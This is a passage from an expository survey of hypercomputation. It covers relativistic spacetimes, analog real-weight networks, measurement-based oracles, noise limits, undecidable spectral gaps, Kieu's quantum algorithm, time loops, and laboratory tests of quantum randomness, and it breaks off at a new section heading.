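Etesi and Németi claim only that classical general relativity permits a device that computes more than a Turing machine. If they are right, the modest physical Church–Turing thesis does not follow from general relativity alone. They do not claim that the universe contains the means to build the device, and they acknowledge that a later theory may overturn what an earlier one allows. For instance, classical electrodynamics implies that an electron orbiting a nucleus must radiate, but quantum mechanics does not.

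The Kerr solution also describes an ideal black hole that is perfectly symmetrical, eternal and surrounded by empty space. Etesi and Németi argue that it is still relevant because a theorem shows that it is the only possible final state of a collapsed rotating star. But that theorem concerns the spacetime outside the hole, while the scheme depends on the region near the inner horizon, where small departures from the ideal solution grow without limit. Astronomers can observe rotating black holes only from outside, so they cannot check what the inner horizon is like.

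Manchak asks whether anyone could bring about a Malament–Hogarth spacetime rather than just happen to live in one. He constructs a spacetime that is fully predictable up to a certain boundary and shows that every possible continuation of that spacetime is Malament–Hogarth, so in that sense the initial conditions guarantee the result. But the proof places no restriction on matter. Einstein's equation assigns some distribution of matter and energy to any geometry, and matter of that kind may not exist. Manchak lists sixteen open questions about whether similar results hold when matter must satisfy a reasonable energy condition.

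Hogarth defends the study of these machines with a dialogue between a sceptic and an enthusiast. The enthusiast points out that a Turing machine is also an idealization, because it needs unlimited tape and time, and a universe that ends in a big crunch would provide neither. Computer scientists would not give up the theory of Turing machines if a law of nature forbade infinite time, so the enthusiast sees no reason to give up the theory of more powerful machines because of cosmic censorship. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it does not make the machines any more likely to exist. Hogarth agrees that the limit of physical computation depends on facts about the world that nobody yet knows.

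In its 2022 revision, the Stanford Encyclopedia still treated it as an open question whether Malament–Hogarth spacetimes could exist in our universe or are only an artefact of the theory. Borsten and Kim's work counts against the black hole and anti-de Sitter schemes in particular. An advocate of either would now have to explain how a computer could withstand or avoid endless thermal radiation, and how an observer could survive crossing the inner horizon.

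## Analog machines that use exact real numbers

Unlike the relativistic schemes, analog schemes can work in finite time, but they need infinite precision. An analog machine represents numbers by continuous quantities such as voltages or lengths, which in theory can take any real value, exact to every decimal place.

The digits of a single real number can encode the answers to infinitely many questions. Bournez and Pouly (2018), in *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation*, give the example of the "Turing number", whose nth binary digit is 1 if the nth Turing machine halts and 0 if it does not. A machine that contained this number and could read its digits would be a halting oracle.

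### Reading answers out of a number

The machine can read the digits using only comparison, multiplication and subtraction. Plain binary is awkward because 0.0111… and 0.1000… are the same number, and the machine would have to tell apart values that are arbitrarily close together. A standard remedy is to write the answers in base 4 using only two digits, such as 1 for "never halts" and 3 for "halts". This leaves a gap between numbers that begin with 1, which are at most 1/2, and numbers that begin with 3, which are at least 3/4.

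Suppose that of the first four programs only the second and third halt. The digits are 1, 3, 3, 1, and the number is

$$x = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{3}{16} + \tfrac{3}{64} + \tfrac{1}{256} = 0.48828125 .$$

The machine reads the first digit by comparing x with 5/8, the middle of the gap. It then multiplies x by 4 and subtracts that digit, which brings the next digit to the front.

| Program | Current number | Above 5/8? | Answer | Next number |
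|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48828125 | no | never halts | 4 × 0.48828125 − 1 = 0.953125 |
| 2 | 0.953125 | yes | halts | 4 × 0.953125 − 3 = 0.8125 |
| 3 | 0.8125 | yes | halts | 4 × 0.8125 − 3 = 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | no | never halts | 4 × 0.25 − 1 = 0 |

A comparison can tolerate an error smaller than 1/8, but each multiplication quadruples any error in the original number. To read the nth digit reliably, the machine needs x to within $\tfrac18 \cdot 4^{-(n-1)}$. If x is a length in metres, the 25th answer requires measuring it to within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, a quarter of the width of a proton. The 58th requires accuracy finer than the Planck length of 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, where physicists expect the ordinary notion of distance to fail. Chaitin's Omega encodes the answers in fewer digits, but any finite number of its digits still shows whether a program halts for only finitely many programs.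 An ordinary program can store a finite list of answers in a table, so the machine can do more than an ordinary computer only if there is no limit to how many digits it can read.

### Networks with real weights

The best-known analog hypercomputer on paper is a neural network. Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, study networks with a fixed, finite number of simple processors, each of which holds a number between 0 and 1. At every tick of a clock, processor i takes the new value

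$$x_i(t+1) = \sigma\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j(t) + \sum_j b_{ij}\,u_j(t) + c_i\Big),$$

where the $u_j$ are the current input bits and the constants a, b and c are the weights. The function σ leaves numbers between 0 and 1 alone, replaces anything smaller by 0 and replaces anything larger by 1. Inputs and outputs are ordinary bits, so only the inside of the network is analog.

What such a network can compute depends on its weights.

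| Weights | In polynomial time | With no time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | What a finite automaton can do | What a finite automaton can do |
| Rational numbers | P | What a Turing machine can do |
| Real numbers | P/poly | Every yes-or-no question about finite strings |

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and no other memory. P is the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the input's length. Siegelmann and Sontag first proved the result for rational weights in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (1991), by building a finite network that simulates a universal Turing machine.

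P/poly extends P with "advice", a string of polynomial length that the machine receives for each input length. The same string serves all inputs of that length, and the advice need not be computable. This makes some uncomputable problems easy. For example, one bit of advice per input length is enough to decide whether the nth program halts if n is written as a row of n ones. If n is written in binary, the input is far shorter, and no network can decide every case in polynomial time.

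The proof for real weights stores an infinite family of circuits in a single weight and keeps all the other weights rational. Each circuit is built from AND, OR and NOT gates and gives the right answers for inputs of one length. Siegelmann and Sontag write the circuits as strings of digits. A 6 starts a level of gates, a 0 starts a gate, the pairs 42, 44 and 22 stand for AND, OR and NOT, and a row of 2s and 4s shows which gates of the level below feed into the gate. For example, 022242 is a NOT gate whose input is the second of three gates. An 8 separates each circuit from the next. The weight is the resulting endless string, read as a number in base 9.

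Because every digit is even, the possible values have gaps between them, as in the base-4 example, and σ alone can do the reading. If q is the current number, its first digit is

$$2\big[\sigma(9q-1)+\sigma(9q-3)+\sigma(9q-5)+\sigma(9q-7)\big],$$

and what remains after a shift is

$$\sigma(9q)-\sigma(9q-1)+\sigma(9q-2)-\cdots+\sigma(9q-8).$$

If q begins with a 4, then 9q is 4 plus a remainder r between 0 and 1. In the first sum, two terms equal 1 and two equal 0, which gives 4. In the second, the first four terms cancel, the fifth is r and the rest are 0, which gives r. The network repeats these steps and counts 8s until it reaches the circuit for the length of its input. Sixteen processors are enough for this retrieval, and fewer than a thousand more run the circuit on the input. A family of circuits can answer any yes-or-no question if the circuits may grow exponentially large, so the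 network can answer every such question in exponential time, and most questions need that long.

Siegelmann and Sontag also prove that in a run of T steps, only the first T bits of each weight, up to a constant factor, can affect the output. A digital computer given those bits could reproduce the run, but no program can supply them for every T.

### Davis's objection

The logician Martin Davis argued in his 2004 essay "The Myth of Hypercomputation" that it is unsurprising that these networks produce uncomputable answers, because someone has put uncomputable numbers in. Theorems support this, since a network whose weights a program can calculate to any accuracy computes nothing that a Turing machine cannot. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (Cabessa and Strozecki, 2023) makes the connection exact by constructing an infinite hierarchy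 of classes between P and P/poly, in which a network's place depends on the Kolmogorov complexity of its weights. The more incompressible information the weights contain, the more the network can compute in polynomial time.

The objection defeats any attempt to build such a network, because setting the weight requires the answers that the network is supposed to provide. It does not rule out that nature has already set some quantity to a useful value. Siegelmann and Sontag had defended real weights on roughly these lines. They argued that the stiffness of a spring or the resistance of a wire affects how a system behaves, even if nobody can measure it exactly and no program can compute it. Over any finite period a rational number would work equally well, but the long-term behaviour depends on the exact value.

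Such constants may well be uncomputable, since nearly all real numbers are, but that alone would not make them useful for solving the halting problem. Gerald Sacks proved in 1963 that, for any given uncomputable problem, the real numbers from which a machine could solve it have total probability zero. A constant that took its value at random would therefore almost certainly be uncomputable and no help with the halting problem. The defence works only if some constant encodes answers to the halting problem, and general facts about real numbers give no reason to expect one.

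Bournez and Pouly treat a proof that a model can hypercompute as a guide to what may need correcting in the model. They mention that Warren D. Smith has used the Church–Turing thesis in this way to argue for changes to physical theories. On this view, the network theorems are sound mathematics, and they cast doubt on the assumption that weights can be exact real numbers.

### What it costs to measure a constant

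Even if nature did supply a useful constant, someone would have to measure it. Edwin Beggs, John Tucker and their colleagues José Félix Costa and Diogo Poças model this as a Turing machine with a physical experiment for an oracle. Bournez and Pouly describe the set-up. The machine writes down a rational number x and pauses while an experiment compares x with an unknown real number a. A balance is the simplest case: a is the mass in one pan and x the mass that the experimenter puts in the other. The closer the two masses are, the longer the balance takes to tip, and the time is

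$$t(x,a) = \frac{C}{|x-a|^{d}}$$

for some positive constants C and d. If the masses are equal, it never tips, so the machine also needs a schedule that tells it when to give up.

If a lies between 0 and 1, the machine can find the binary digits of a by trying x = 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, and so on, halving the range each time. On the nth trial x is within $2^{-n}$ of a, so the trial takes at least $C\,2^{dn}$. If C is one second and d is 1, the tenth digit takes at least 17 minutes, the twentieth 12 days, the thirtieth 34 years and the fifty-ninth longer than the age of the universe. Siegelmann and Sontag's network, by contrast, reads each digit of its weight in the same small number of steps.

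In polynomial time the machine can therefore obtain only about log n digits for an input of length n. Beggs and colleagues find that, for a broad class of experiments, the upper limit is BPP//log\*, the class of problems a randomized machine can solve in polynomial time with advice of logarithmic length. This class still includes problems that no Turing machine can solve. For example, with suitable digits, the machine could determine whether the kth program halts if the question were given as a row of $2^k$ ones. Beggs and colleagues can also reach P/poly, but they do so by giving the machine an uncomputable interface to the experiment.

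Some experiments give less information than a balance does. In one type, which includes versions of the photoelectric effect and Rutherford scattering, the apparatus responds only if x is above a, and otherwise the machine waits until its time runs out. Another type shows only which of two trial values is closer to a.

The test mass need not be exact. If its error is random with a known uniform distribution, the machine can repeat one weighing many times and estimate a from how often each side sinks. The uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of trials, so each further binary digit takes about four times as many trials. Cabessa and Strozecki describe similar networks with rational weights and a random source whose probability is an exact real number, which raises their computational power from P to BPP/log\*. Both schemes tolerate random outcomes as long as the underlying constant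 stays fixed. A real lump of metal gains and loses atoms, so its mass is not fixed beyond a few dozen binary digits.

### A wave that starts out computable

Pour-El and Richards proved in *The wave equation with computable initial data* (1981) that a sound-like wave in three dimensions can start from a shape that a program can calculate to any accuracy and later have a value that no program can calculate. Davis's objection has less force against this result because the starting shape is computable.

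Boche and Pohl (2022), in *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability*, give a short derivation. Let the wave start at rest with the same height q(r) at every point at distance r from a centre, and choose units in which it travels at speed 1. Everything that starts at distance t then reaches the centre at the same moment, and the height there is

$$u(t,0) = q(t) + t\,q'(t).$$

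Because of the focusing, the result depends on q′, the slope of the starting shape. A function can be computable even when its slope at some point is not, because a ripple can be very low and still steep.

A small construction shows how halting answers can get into the slope. If program i halts, let $s_i$ be the number of steps it takes, and near r = 1 set

$$q(r) = \sum_{i\ \text{halts}} 2^{-i}\cdot 2^{-s_i}\sin\!\big(2^{s_i}(r-1)\big),$$

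with a smooth cut-off further away. To calculate q to within $2^{-n}$, run the first n programs for n steps each and add the ripples of those that have halted. Every ripple left out is so low that together they cannot matter. At r = 1 the height q is zero, but each ripple contributes $2^{-i}$ to the slope however late its program halts. The height of the wave at the centre at time 1 is therefore

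$$u(1,0) = \sum_{i\ \text{halts}} 2^{-i},$$

which is the Turing number. Pour-El and Ning Zhong went further in 1997 with a computable starting shape whose later values are nowhere computable. *On Measurement and Computation* (2011) traces their construction to an uncomputable number of the same form.

The result depends on the norm, which measures the size of a function and therefore the error in an approximation. Pour-El and Richards use the uniform norm, under which a function's size is its greatest height. A ripple of height $2^{-s}$ is tiny in this norm, but focusing can raise it to a height of about 1, so there is no limit to how much the wave can magnify an error. *The First Main Theorem and Its Applications* (2017), a chapter of a book they first published in 1989, gives a general criterion. Under mild conditions, a linear process turns computable data into computable results exactly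 when it is bounded, meaning that it magnifies size by at most some fixed factor.

The energy norm measures a wave by its slopes and speeds instead of its heights. Waves conserve energy, so in this norm the process is bounded and computable data stay computable. The starting shape in the example above is not computable in the energy norm, because a low ripple that has yet to appear may carry a lot of energy. *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable* (Weihrauch and Zhong, 1999) similarly shows that a program can compute the later wave if its input describes the starting wave's slopes as well as its heights. A program can also do so in Sobolev spaces, whose norms include slopes.

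In one dimension, waves do not focus, and the formula for the later wave contains no slopes, so continuous computable data give a computable wave. How long the calculation takes still depends on how the data are described. *Complexity Theory for Integrable Functions* (2026) shows that even when a program can quickly calculate smooth starting data, finding a later value can be as hard as certain counting problems that complexity theorists believe are intractable. But if a program can quickly calculate the data in a form based on their Fourier series, it can also quickly calculate the later wave.

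Could anyone use the three-dimensional wave as a computer? Weihrauch (2000), in *non-computable waves*, examines three attempts:

- The experimenter prepares the starting wave exactly. This would mean guaranteeing infinitely many properties of it, and measurement can guarantee only finitely many.
- The experimenter runs a series of trials whose starting heights match the ideal wave ever more closely. The later waves need not converge to anything, because steep ripples too low to detect can still change the result.
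- The experimenter matches the slopes as well. The later waves now converge to the uncomputable one, but no program can list the slopes to aim for.

In the example above, the slope at r = 1 is the Turing number itself, so the third experimenter would need the halting answers in advance. Davis's objection therefore applies again once the experimenter has to prepare the wave physically. If distances are in metres, a program that halts after 36 steps needs a ripple about 9 × 10⁻¹¹ metres long, roughly the width of an atom. The wave equation treats air or water as continuous, so it does not describe either at that scale. Boche and Pohl also warn anyone who simulates waves that no program can reliably confirm from the starting data that a later value is computable, or that it is not.

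### What noise leaves

Siegelmann and Sontag describe their networks as mildly robust. For any running time T, a small enough error leaves the output unchanged up to T. But the tolerable error shrinks exponentially as T grows, while a physical device's noise level stays roughly the same however long it runs. In the base-9 code, each shift multiplies an error by nine, so an error of one in a million exceeds the gap of 1/9 between neighbouring blocks of values after six shifts.

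Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen studied analog machines with noise in 1998. In their model, a small random error enters at every step, the machine's state stays within a bounded region, and the machine must give the right answer with a probability that exceeds one half by a fixed margin. They proved that such a machine can compute no more than a finite automaton can, even if its weights are exact real numbers. Noise makes nearby states indistinguishable, and a bounded region has room for only finitely many distinguishable states. The machine therefore cannot hypercompute, or even simulate an arbitrary Turing machine.

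Maass and Sontag showed a year later that Gaussian noise is even more limiting. A network subject to it cannot even recognize the strings that begin with a 0, a trivial task for a finite automaton. Gaussian noise can move the network from any state to any region of its state space, so at each step there is some fixed chance c that the next state does not depend on the previous one. The chance that any dependence remains after k steps is at most $(1-c)^k$. If c is 10 per cent, this falls below one third after 11 steps, and the answer of a network that may err at most a third of the time cannot depend on any input before those steps.

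Noise has a similar effect on physical systems in general. Some noiseless systems have uncomputable long-run statistics, such as the share of time a moving point spends in each region. Mark Braverman, Alexander Grigo and Cristóbal Rojas proved in 2012 that a small amount of random noise makes these statistics computable. In 2015, Braverman, Rojas and Jonathan Schneider proposed that a physical system with memory s can solve only problems that a Turing machine could solve with an amount of tape polynomial in s, even if the system runs for ever. Memory here means the most information the system can carry from one instant to the next. Bournez and Pouly report that the proposal holds for several classes of motion and noise in a bounded space, but it remains a postulate about physics as a whole.

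Every real computer is noisy, but these theorems do not make ordinary computers impossible. A digital machine restores each bit to a clean 0 or 1 before errors can build up, and it gains capacity by adding more components of the same modest precision. An exact real number cannot be restored this way, because once its far digits are smaller than the noise, nothing in the machine distinguishes the right digits from wrong ones.

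Repeated measurement of a constant is a partial exception, because noise affects the readings but not the constant itself. This method would require a digital computer to process the readings and a natural constant that had a useful value and stayed fixed to unlimited precision. The theorems assume that such a constant exists, so they are not evidence that it does.

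## Quantum physics: undecidable properties, random outcomes and laboratory tests

Quantum physics enters the debate about hypercomputation for three unrelated reasons. Some properties of idealized quantum materials are undecidable, a few proposed quantum devices would solve undecidable problems if they worked, and quantum measurements produce random sequences that almost certainly no program could print. Only a working device would be a hypercomputer, but people often cite the undecidable properties and the random sequences as if they showed that nature performs hypercomputation.

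### Undecidable properties of infinite materials

The spectral gap of a quantum system is the difference between its lowest possible energy, which it has in its ground state, and the next lowest. The gap governs much of a material's behaviour at low temperatures, and several famous open problems concern whether a particular system has one. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, proved that no algorithm can determine for every material whether it has a gap.

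Their materials are square grids of L × L identical particles. Each particle has a fixed, finite number of states and interacts only with its neighbours, under the same rules everywhere, so a few finite matrices describe the whole material. Let λ₀ and λ₁ be the two lowest energies of the grid. The material is gapped if it has a single ground state and

$$\lambda_1(L) - \lambda_0(L) \ge \gamma > 0 \quad\text{for all sufficiently large } L.$$

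A material is gapless if the energies above the lowest merge into a continuum as L grows without limit. For every whole number n, Cubitt and colleagues construct a material that has a gap of at least 1 if a universal Turing machine halts on input n, and is gapless if the machine runs forever.

The construction uses an idea of Richard Feynman's, which is to put the whole history of a computation into a ground state. For a run of T steps, the ground state is

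$$\frac{|0\rangle|\psi_0\rangle + |1\rangle|\psi_1\rangle + \cdots + |T\rangle|\psi_T\rangle}{\sqrt{T+1}} .$$

Here $|\psi_t\rangle$ is the machine's configuration after t steps and $|t\rangle$ is a clock reading. All the steps are present at once rather than run one after another. One entry of the matrices encodes the digits of n, and the computation begins by reading them out. A penalty on the halting configuration raises the energy if the machine halts.

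One copy of the computation is not enough, because the penalty fades towards zero as the run gets longer. Cubitt and colleagues therefore add a layer of tiles whose pattern never repeats but contains squares of many sizes, each a power of 4. They place a copy of the computation along one edge of every square. If the machine halts, each square large enough for the run to reach the halt adds a small penalty, and the total grows with the area of the grid. The particles also have a spare state, which has zero energy and does no computing. When the penalties raise the energy of the computing states above zero, the spare state becomes the ground state, with a gap above it. If the machine never halts, the computing states keep the lowest energy, and a gapless system coupled to them supplies the continuum of energy levels.

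Building such a material and measuring its gap would not solve the halting problem, because a real sample is finite and an ordinary computer can calculate the energies of a finite grid to any accuracy. If the machine halts, a growing grid looks gapless until it reaches some threshold size, when a gap of 1 appears. No computable function of n bounds that size, since otherwise one could calculate the energies at the bound and decide whether the machine halts. A physicist who sees no gap in a sample therefore learns only that the machine does not halt within the space available there, which one could also learn by running the program for a limited time.

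A finite sample's gap can also depend on its edges. In *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*, Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026) avoid this by defining the gap through the energy cost of local disturbances in an infinite system without edges. This bulk gap is undecidable too. They give an algorithm whose upper bounds converge to it, and prove that no algorithm can supply converging lower bounds for every system. In the chains of particles they construct, the bulk gap is zero if a given program halts and at least 4 if it does not. If the program halts, the upper bounds eventually fall below 4, but if they have not fallen yet, they may still do so later, just as a program that is still running may still halt.

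The undecidable behaviour can also depend on impossibly exact forces. In 2020, Johannes Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues extended the theorem to one-dimensional chains, with the halting and non-halting cases reversed, so the chain is gapless if the machine halts. The chain divides into segments, each with its own copy of the computation. The energy penalty for a boundary between segments exactly cancels a matching gain, leaving a tiny energy bonus for any segment long enough for the machine to halt. For a segment of length w, the bonus is at most $2^{-2^w}$ in suitable units.

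Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, add an energy penalty ε to each boundary and prove the problem then becomes decidable, however small ε is. Segments whose bonus is smaller than ε no longer lower the total energy, so a machine that needs a segment that long to halt has the same effect as one that never halts. If ε is one billionth, every segment of length 5 or more is too long, because $2^{-32}$ is less than a billionth. This result applies to one particular construction and does not affect the general theorem. Cubitt and colleagues did not know how stable their own grids were and describe them as highly artificial.

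### Unprovable facts and a universe that runs

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, argue from undecidability that the universe cannot be a computer simulation. They treat a future theory of quantum gravity as a formal system that is consistent, has finitely many axioms and can express arithmetic. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that such a system cannot prove some true statements. Faizal and colleagues take these to include physical facts, such as which microscopic state a black hole is in, and they cite the spectral gap theorem among their evidence that physics contains undecidable facts. They argue that a simulation would leave those facts out because it can only follow an algorithm.

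Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that this confuses what a theory can prove with what its rules can produce. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells changes according to a few simple rules, and no algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down. Yet any laptop can calculate each successive state of a finite pattern without determining whether the pattern will settle. Redden argues that the universe would be beyond simulation only if some step in its evolution depended on the answer to an undecidable question, which would be hypercomputation.

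The reply is right about the central inference. Faizal and colleagues add to their theory a "truth predicate" that certifies unprovable truths and that, by definition, no algorithm can reproduce. If something in nature corresponded to this predicate, no algorithm could simulate nature, but undecidability theorems give no reason to think that anything does. Redden also mistakenly attributes the lack of working hypercomputers to the Church–Turing thesis, which concerns only what a person can calculate by rote, but the reply's argument does not need this claim.

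### Kieu's quantum algorithm

The physicist Tien Kieu proposed a device in *Quantum Algorithm for Hilbert's Tenth Problem*. Hilbert's tenth problem is to find a method for deciding whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. It is equivalent to the halting problem, so no program can solve it.

Write the equation as $D(x_1,\dots,x_k)=0$, where each unknown is a whole number from 0 upwards. Kieu represents each unknown by the number of energy quanta in an oscillator, such as the number of photons in a mode of light, and sets the system's energy to

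$$H_P = \big[D(N_1,\dots,N_k)\big]^2 ,$$

where $N_i$ counts the quanta in oscillator i. The lowest possible energy is zero if the equation has a solution and at least 1 if it has none. To find the ground state, the experimenter prepares the known ground state of a simpler system, $H_I$, and changes one system gradually into the other over a time T:

$$H(t) = \Big(1-\frac{t}{T}\Big)H_I + \frac{t}{T}H_P .$$

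A system that changes slowly enough stays close to its ground state, according to the adiabatic theorem. The experimenter then measures the numbers of quanta and puts them into the equation. The equation has a solution if these numbers solve it, but if they do not, and the system was in its ground state, then none of the infinitely many candidates is a solution.

The method requires a way to recognize the ground state, because nobody knows in advance how slowly the system must evolve to reach it. Kieu's rule is to repeat the experiment with longer and longer T until some outcome has a probability above one half, and to take that outcome as the ground state. *Quantum adiabatic algorithm for Hilbert's tenth problem* proves the rule for systems with two states and argues that it extends to the infinitely many states the method needs. In 2006, Warren D. Smith published counterexamples in which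 small systems end up, with high probability, in a state other than the ground state. A user who followed the rule could therefore conclude that an equation has no solution when it does.

Another objection is that an ordinary program could simulate the whole procedure. For each T, it could calculate the oscillators' evolution to any accuracy by tracking enough of their states, then apply Kieu's stopping rule to the result. If the rule always worked, the program would solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which no ordinary program can do. Kieu holds that the known impossibility arguments do not cover his algorithm. In *Hypercomputability of quantum adiabatic processes* he stresses that its answers are correct only with high probability and that it uses an unbounded space of states. Neither feature obviously prevents the simulation, since a program can calculate probabilities and enlarge the space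 it tracks as needed.

The device would also need infinite precision. Take the equation

$$x^2 - 61(y+1)^2 - 1 = 0 .$$

Its smallest solution has x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,979. If the apparatus sets the coefficient 61 too high by one part in 10¹⁵, the energy at that solution is nearly ten million instead of zero. The energy at x = 8, y = 0 is still about 4, so the solution is no longer the ground state. Other equations have far larger smallest solutions, and no computable function of the equation bounds their size. Müller lists infinitely precise measurement of quantum states among the infinities that hypercomputer proposals require.

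Stannett still considered the question open in 2008, when a further reply from Kieu was due to appear. But the method needs a reliable way to recognize the ground state, and Smith's counterexamples show that Kieu's rule for doing so is unreliable.

### Time loops

Closed timelike curves, mentioned earlier as one kind of Malament–Hogarth spacetime, would let a computer send data into its own past. David Deutsch's 1991 model of them does not require the computer to run for ever.

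Deutsch's model requires whatever travels round the loop to be consistent with itself. If the computer turns a probability distribution D over strings into S(D), nature must supply a distribution for which

$$S(D) = D .$$

This deals with the paradox of the traveller who goes back and kills her grandfather. She is born with probability one half, so she prevents her birth with probability one half, which is consistent.

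Aaronson, Bavarian and Gueltrini (2016), in *Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves*, use the condition to solve the halting problem. The string in the loop is supposed to be a record of the first t steps of a program p. The computer checks it and acts as follows:

- If the record shows p halting, the computer sends it back unchanged and reports "halts".
- If the record is correct but p has not halted yet, the computer reports "never halts". With probability one half it adds the next step to the record, and otherwise it starts again with an empty record.
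- If the string is not a correct record, the computer replaces it with an empty one and reports "never halts".

Suppose p halts after three steps. An empty record has a one-in-eight chance of growing to the full three steps before a reset, and the full record never changes. Any distribution that gives shorter records some probability must change, because some of that probability always moves to the full record. The only consistent distribution therefore gives the full record probability 1, and the computer reports "halts".

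If p never halts, half the total probability returns to the empty record on each pass, and each longer record receives half the probability of the one before it. The only consistent distribution gives records of 0, 1, 2 and so on steps probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The computer then reports "never halts" with certainty, even though the record it reads averages only one step.

A computer with such a loop can solve exactly the same problems as a Turing machine with a halting oracle, and Aaronson and colleagues prove that a quantum computer in the loop does no better. The loop must be able to carry strings of any length, because the record of a halting program grows with the length of its run. If a program can calculate a limit on the average length in advance, the loop solves only computable problems. A loop with such a limit could still be very useful, since one restricted to a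 polynomial number of bits solves every problem in PSPACE, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

The result also depends on Deutsch's condition. Seth Lloyd and colleagues proposed a rival model in which only histories that return the loop to its starting state occur. Aaronson and colleagues find that this model gives only computable answers, unless it may also discard histories in which the computer runs for ever. Even under Deutsch's condition, the consistent history might be unhelpful, for example one in which nobody ever switches the computer on. Nobody knows whether closed timelike curves can exist. Creating one seems to require exotic conditions such as negative energy density, and Aaronson and colleagues are content for readers to take the halting result as further evidence against such curves.

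### Random sequences and computable functions

An endless sequence of fair coin flips is almost surely uncomputable. The probability that the first n flips match any particular computable sequence is $2^{-n}$, which shrinks to zero as n grows. There are only countably many programs, and therefore only countably many computable sequences, so the probability of matching any of them is also zero. If quantum measurements are like fair flips, a device that made them forever would almost certainly produce a sequence that no program can print.

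Access to fair random bits would still not help anyone compute an uncomputable function, as Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved in 1956. Suppose a machine with such access answers every question correctly with a probability above one half. An ordinary program can simulate the machine on every possible sequence of bits, giving each branch that uses $n$ bits a weight of $2^{-n}$. It adds up the weights of the branches that have answered "yes" and, separately, of those that have answered "no". Once either total exceeds one half, that answer must be right. If five of the eight branches with three bits have answered "yes", for instance, the total for "yes" is already 5/8. One of the totals always passes one half eventually, so the function is computable. As Aaronson and colleagues remark, differences between deterministic, randomized and quantum machines do not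 affect what is computable.

The proof assumes that a program can calculate the probabilities. A coin with an uncomputable bias could act as an oracle for the digits of that bias, much like the constants of nature that analog machines would measure. Fair bits don't help, because by Sacks's theorem the chance that a random sequence contains usable answers to the halting problem is zero. A random number generator is therefore not a hypercomputer, even though its output is uncomputable. The output is uncomputable because it has no pattern, and another run of the same device would produce a different sequence.

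### Laboratory tests of quantum random bits

Several groups have nevertheless tried to detect uncomputability in quantum random bits. *How Random Is Quantum Randomness?* (Calude, Dinneen and Dumitrescu, 2009) compared quantum and computable strings of 2³² bits, about 4.3 billion. The quantum strings came from Quantis, a commercial generator, and from a laboratory in Vienna. The computable strings came from the programs Mathematica and Maple and from the binary digits of π. Some differences between the two kinds were statistically significant. In *Experimental Evidence of Quantum Randomness Incomputability* (2010), the same researchers and Karl Svozil presented finite tests as evidence that quantum randomness is uncomputable.

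A later study with better controls did not confirm this. Abbott, Calude and colleagues (2018), in *Experimentally Probing the Algorithmic Randomness and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness*, took 80 strings from each of six sources, with 2²⁶ (about 67 million) bits per string. The sources were a quantum generator based on a three-state superconducting circuit, the digits of π, and four pseudorandom generators, which are programs that stretch a short seed into a long, random-looking string.

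Their main tests use random bits to check whether a number n is prime. The Solovay–Strassen test picks a number a below n and checks whether

$$\left(\frac{a}{n}\right) \equiv a^{(n-1)/2} \pmod n ,$$

where the symbol on the left is the Jacobi symbol, which is easy to calculate. If n is an odd prime, every a passes. If n is an odd composite number, at least half of the possible choices fail and so expose it. Gregory Chaitin and Jacob Schwartz proved in 1978 that if the choices come from a sufficiently long and incompressible string, the test never mistakes a composite number for a prime. Incompressible strings might therefore do this job better than the output of a short program.

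Abbott and colleagues used the strings to test all 246,683 Carmichael numbers of up to 16 digits. Carmichael numbers are composite numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, that pass some tests for primality. The sources did not differ significantly in the number of choices needed to show that all the numbers were composite, or in the number of bits used when the choices followed Chaitin and Schwartz's method.

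The quantum strings did outperform several of the others on a simpler count of the bits used. Abbott and colleagues then swapped the 0s and 1s and repeated the test. Swapping cannot make an uncomputable sequence computable, so an advantage due to uncomputability should have survived. Instead, the quantum strings did worse by about the same amount. The likely cause was a slight excess of zeros from imperfections in the apparatus.

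The remaining test counted outright failures of the Chaitin–Schwartz method. Failures are so rare for large numbers that Abbott and colleagues had to use all ten odd composite numbers below 50. The quantum strings differed significantly from those of three pseudorandom generators, but the difference disappeared after swapping. Abbott and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of uncomputability.

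Kavulich, Van Deren and Schlosshauer (2021), in *Searching for evidence of algorithmic randomness and incomputability*, repeated the tests on a larger scale, with 100 strings of about 1.7 billion bits from each source and more than eight million Carmichael numbers. Larger samples can reveal smaller differences between particular generators, but no sample, however large, can show that a source is uncomputable, because a program can store any finite string, print it and then print zeros for ever. Changing the first trillion bits of an endless sequence also never affects whether it is computable.

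Passing statistical tests does not show that a source is uncomputable. Abbott and colleagues imagine a box that prints the binary digits of π from the ten-billionth onwards. Its output passes all the standard tests, yet a short program generates it. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed that a short program also generates the whole universe, so that radioactive decay only looks random. Stannett notes that this proposal predicts hidden regularities between measurements on distant entangled particles. Finding a short program that reproduced the results would be strong evidence for Schmidhuber's view, but a failed search would leave open the possibility that the program is longer or harder to find. Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil (2007), in *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?*, raise the same difficulty for any black box that people can test only finitely often.

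The case for uncomputable quantum sequences therefore rests on physical theory. The Kochen–Specker theorem shows that measurements on a system with three or more states cannot all have predetermined results if each result must be independent of which compatible measurements are made with it. Abbott and colleagues chose a three-state generator so that the theorem would apply. Under a further assumption about what makes a result computable in advance, an ideal generator of this type that ran for ever would produce an uncomputable sequence with certainty, not merely with probability one. Even so, an agent needs no uncomputable hypothesis to predict its bits, because the universal prior M already includes fair coin flips.

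## Thought experiments about a box that answers halting questions

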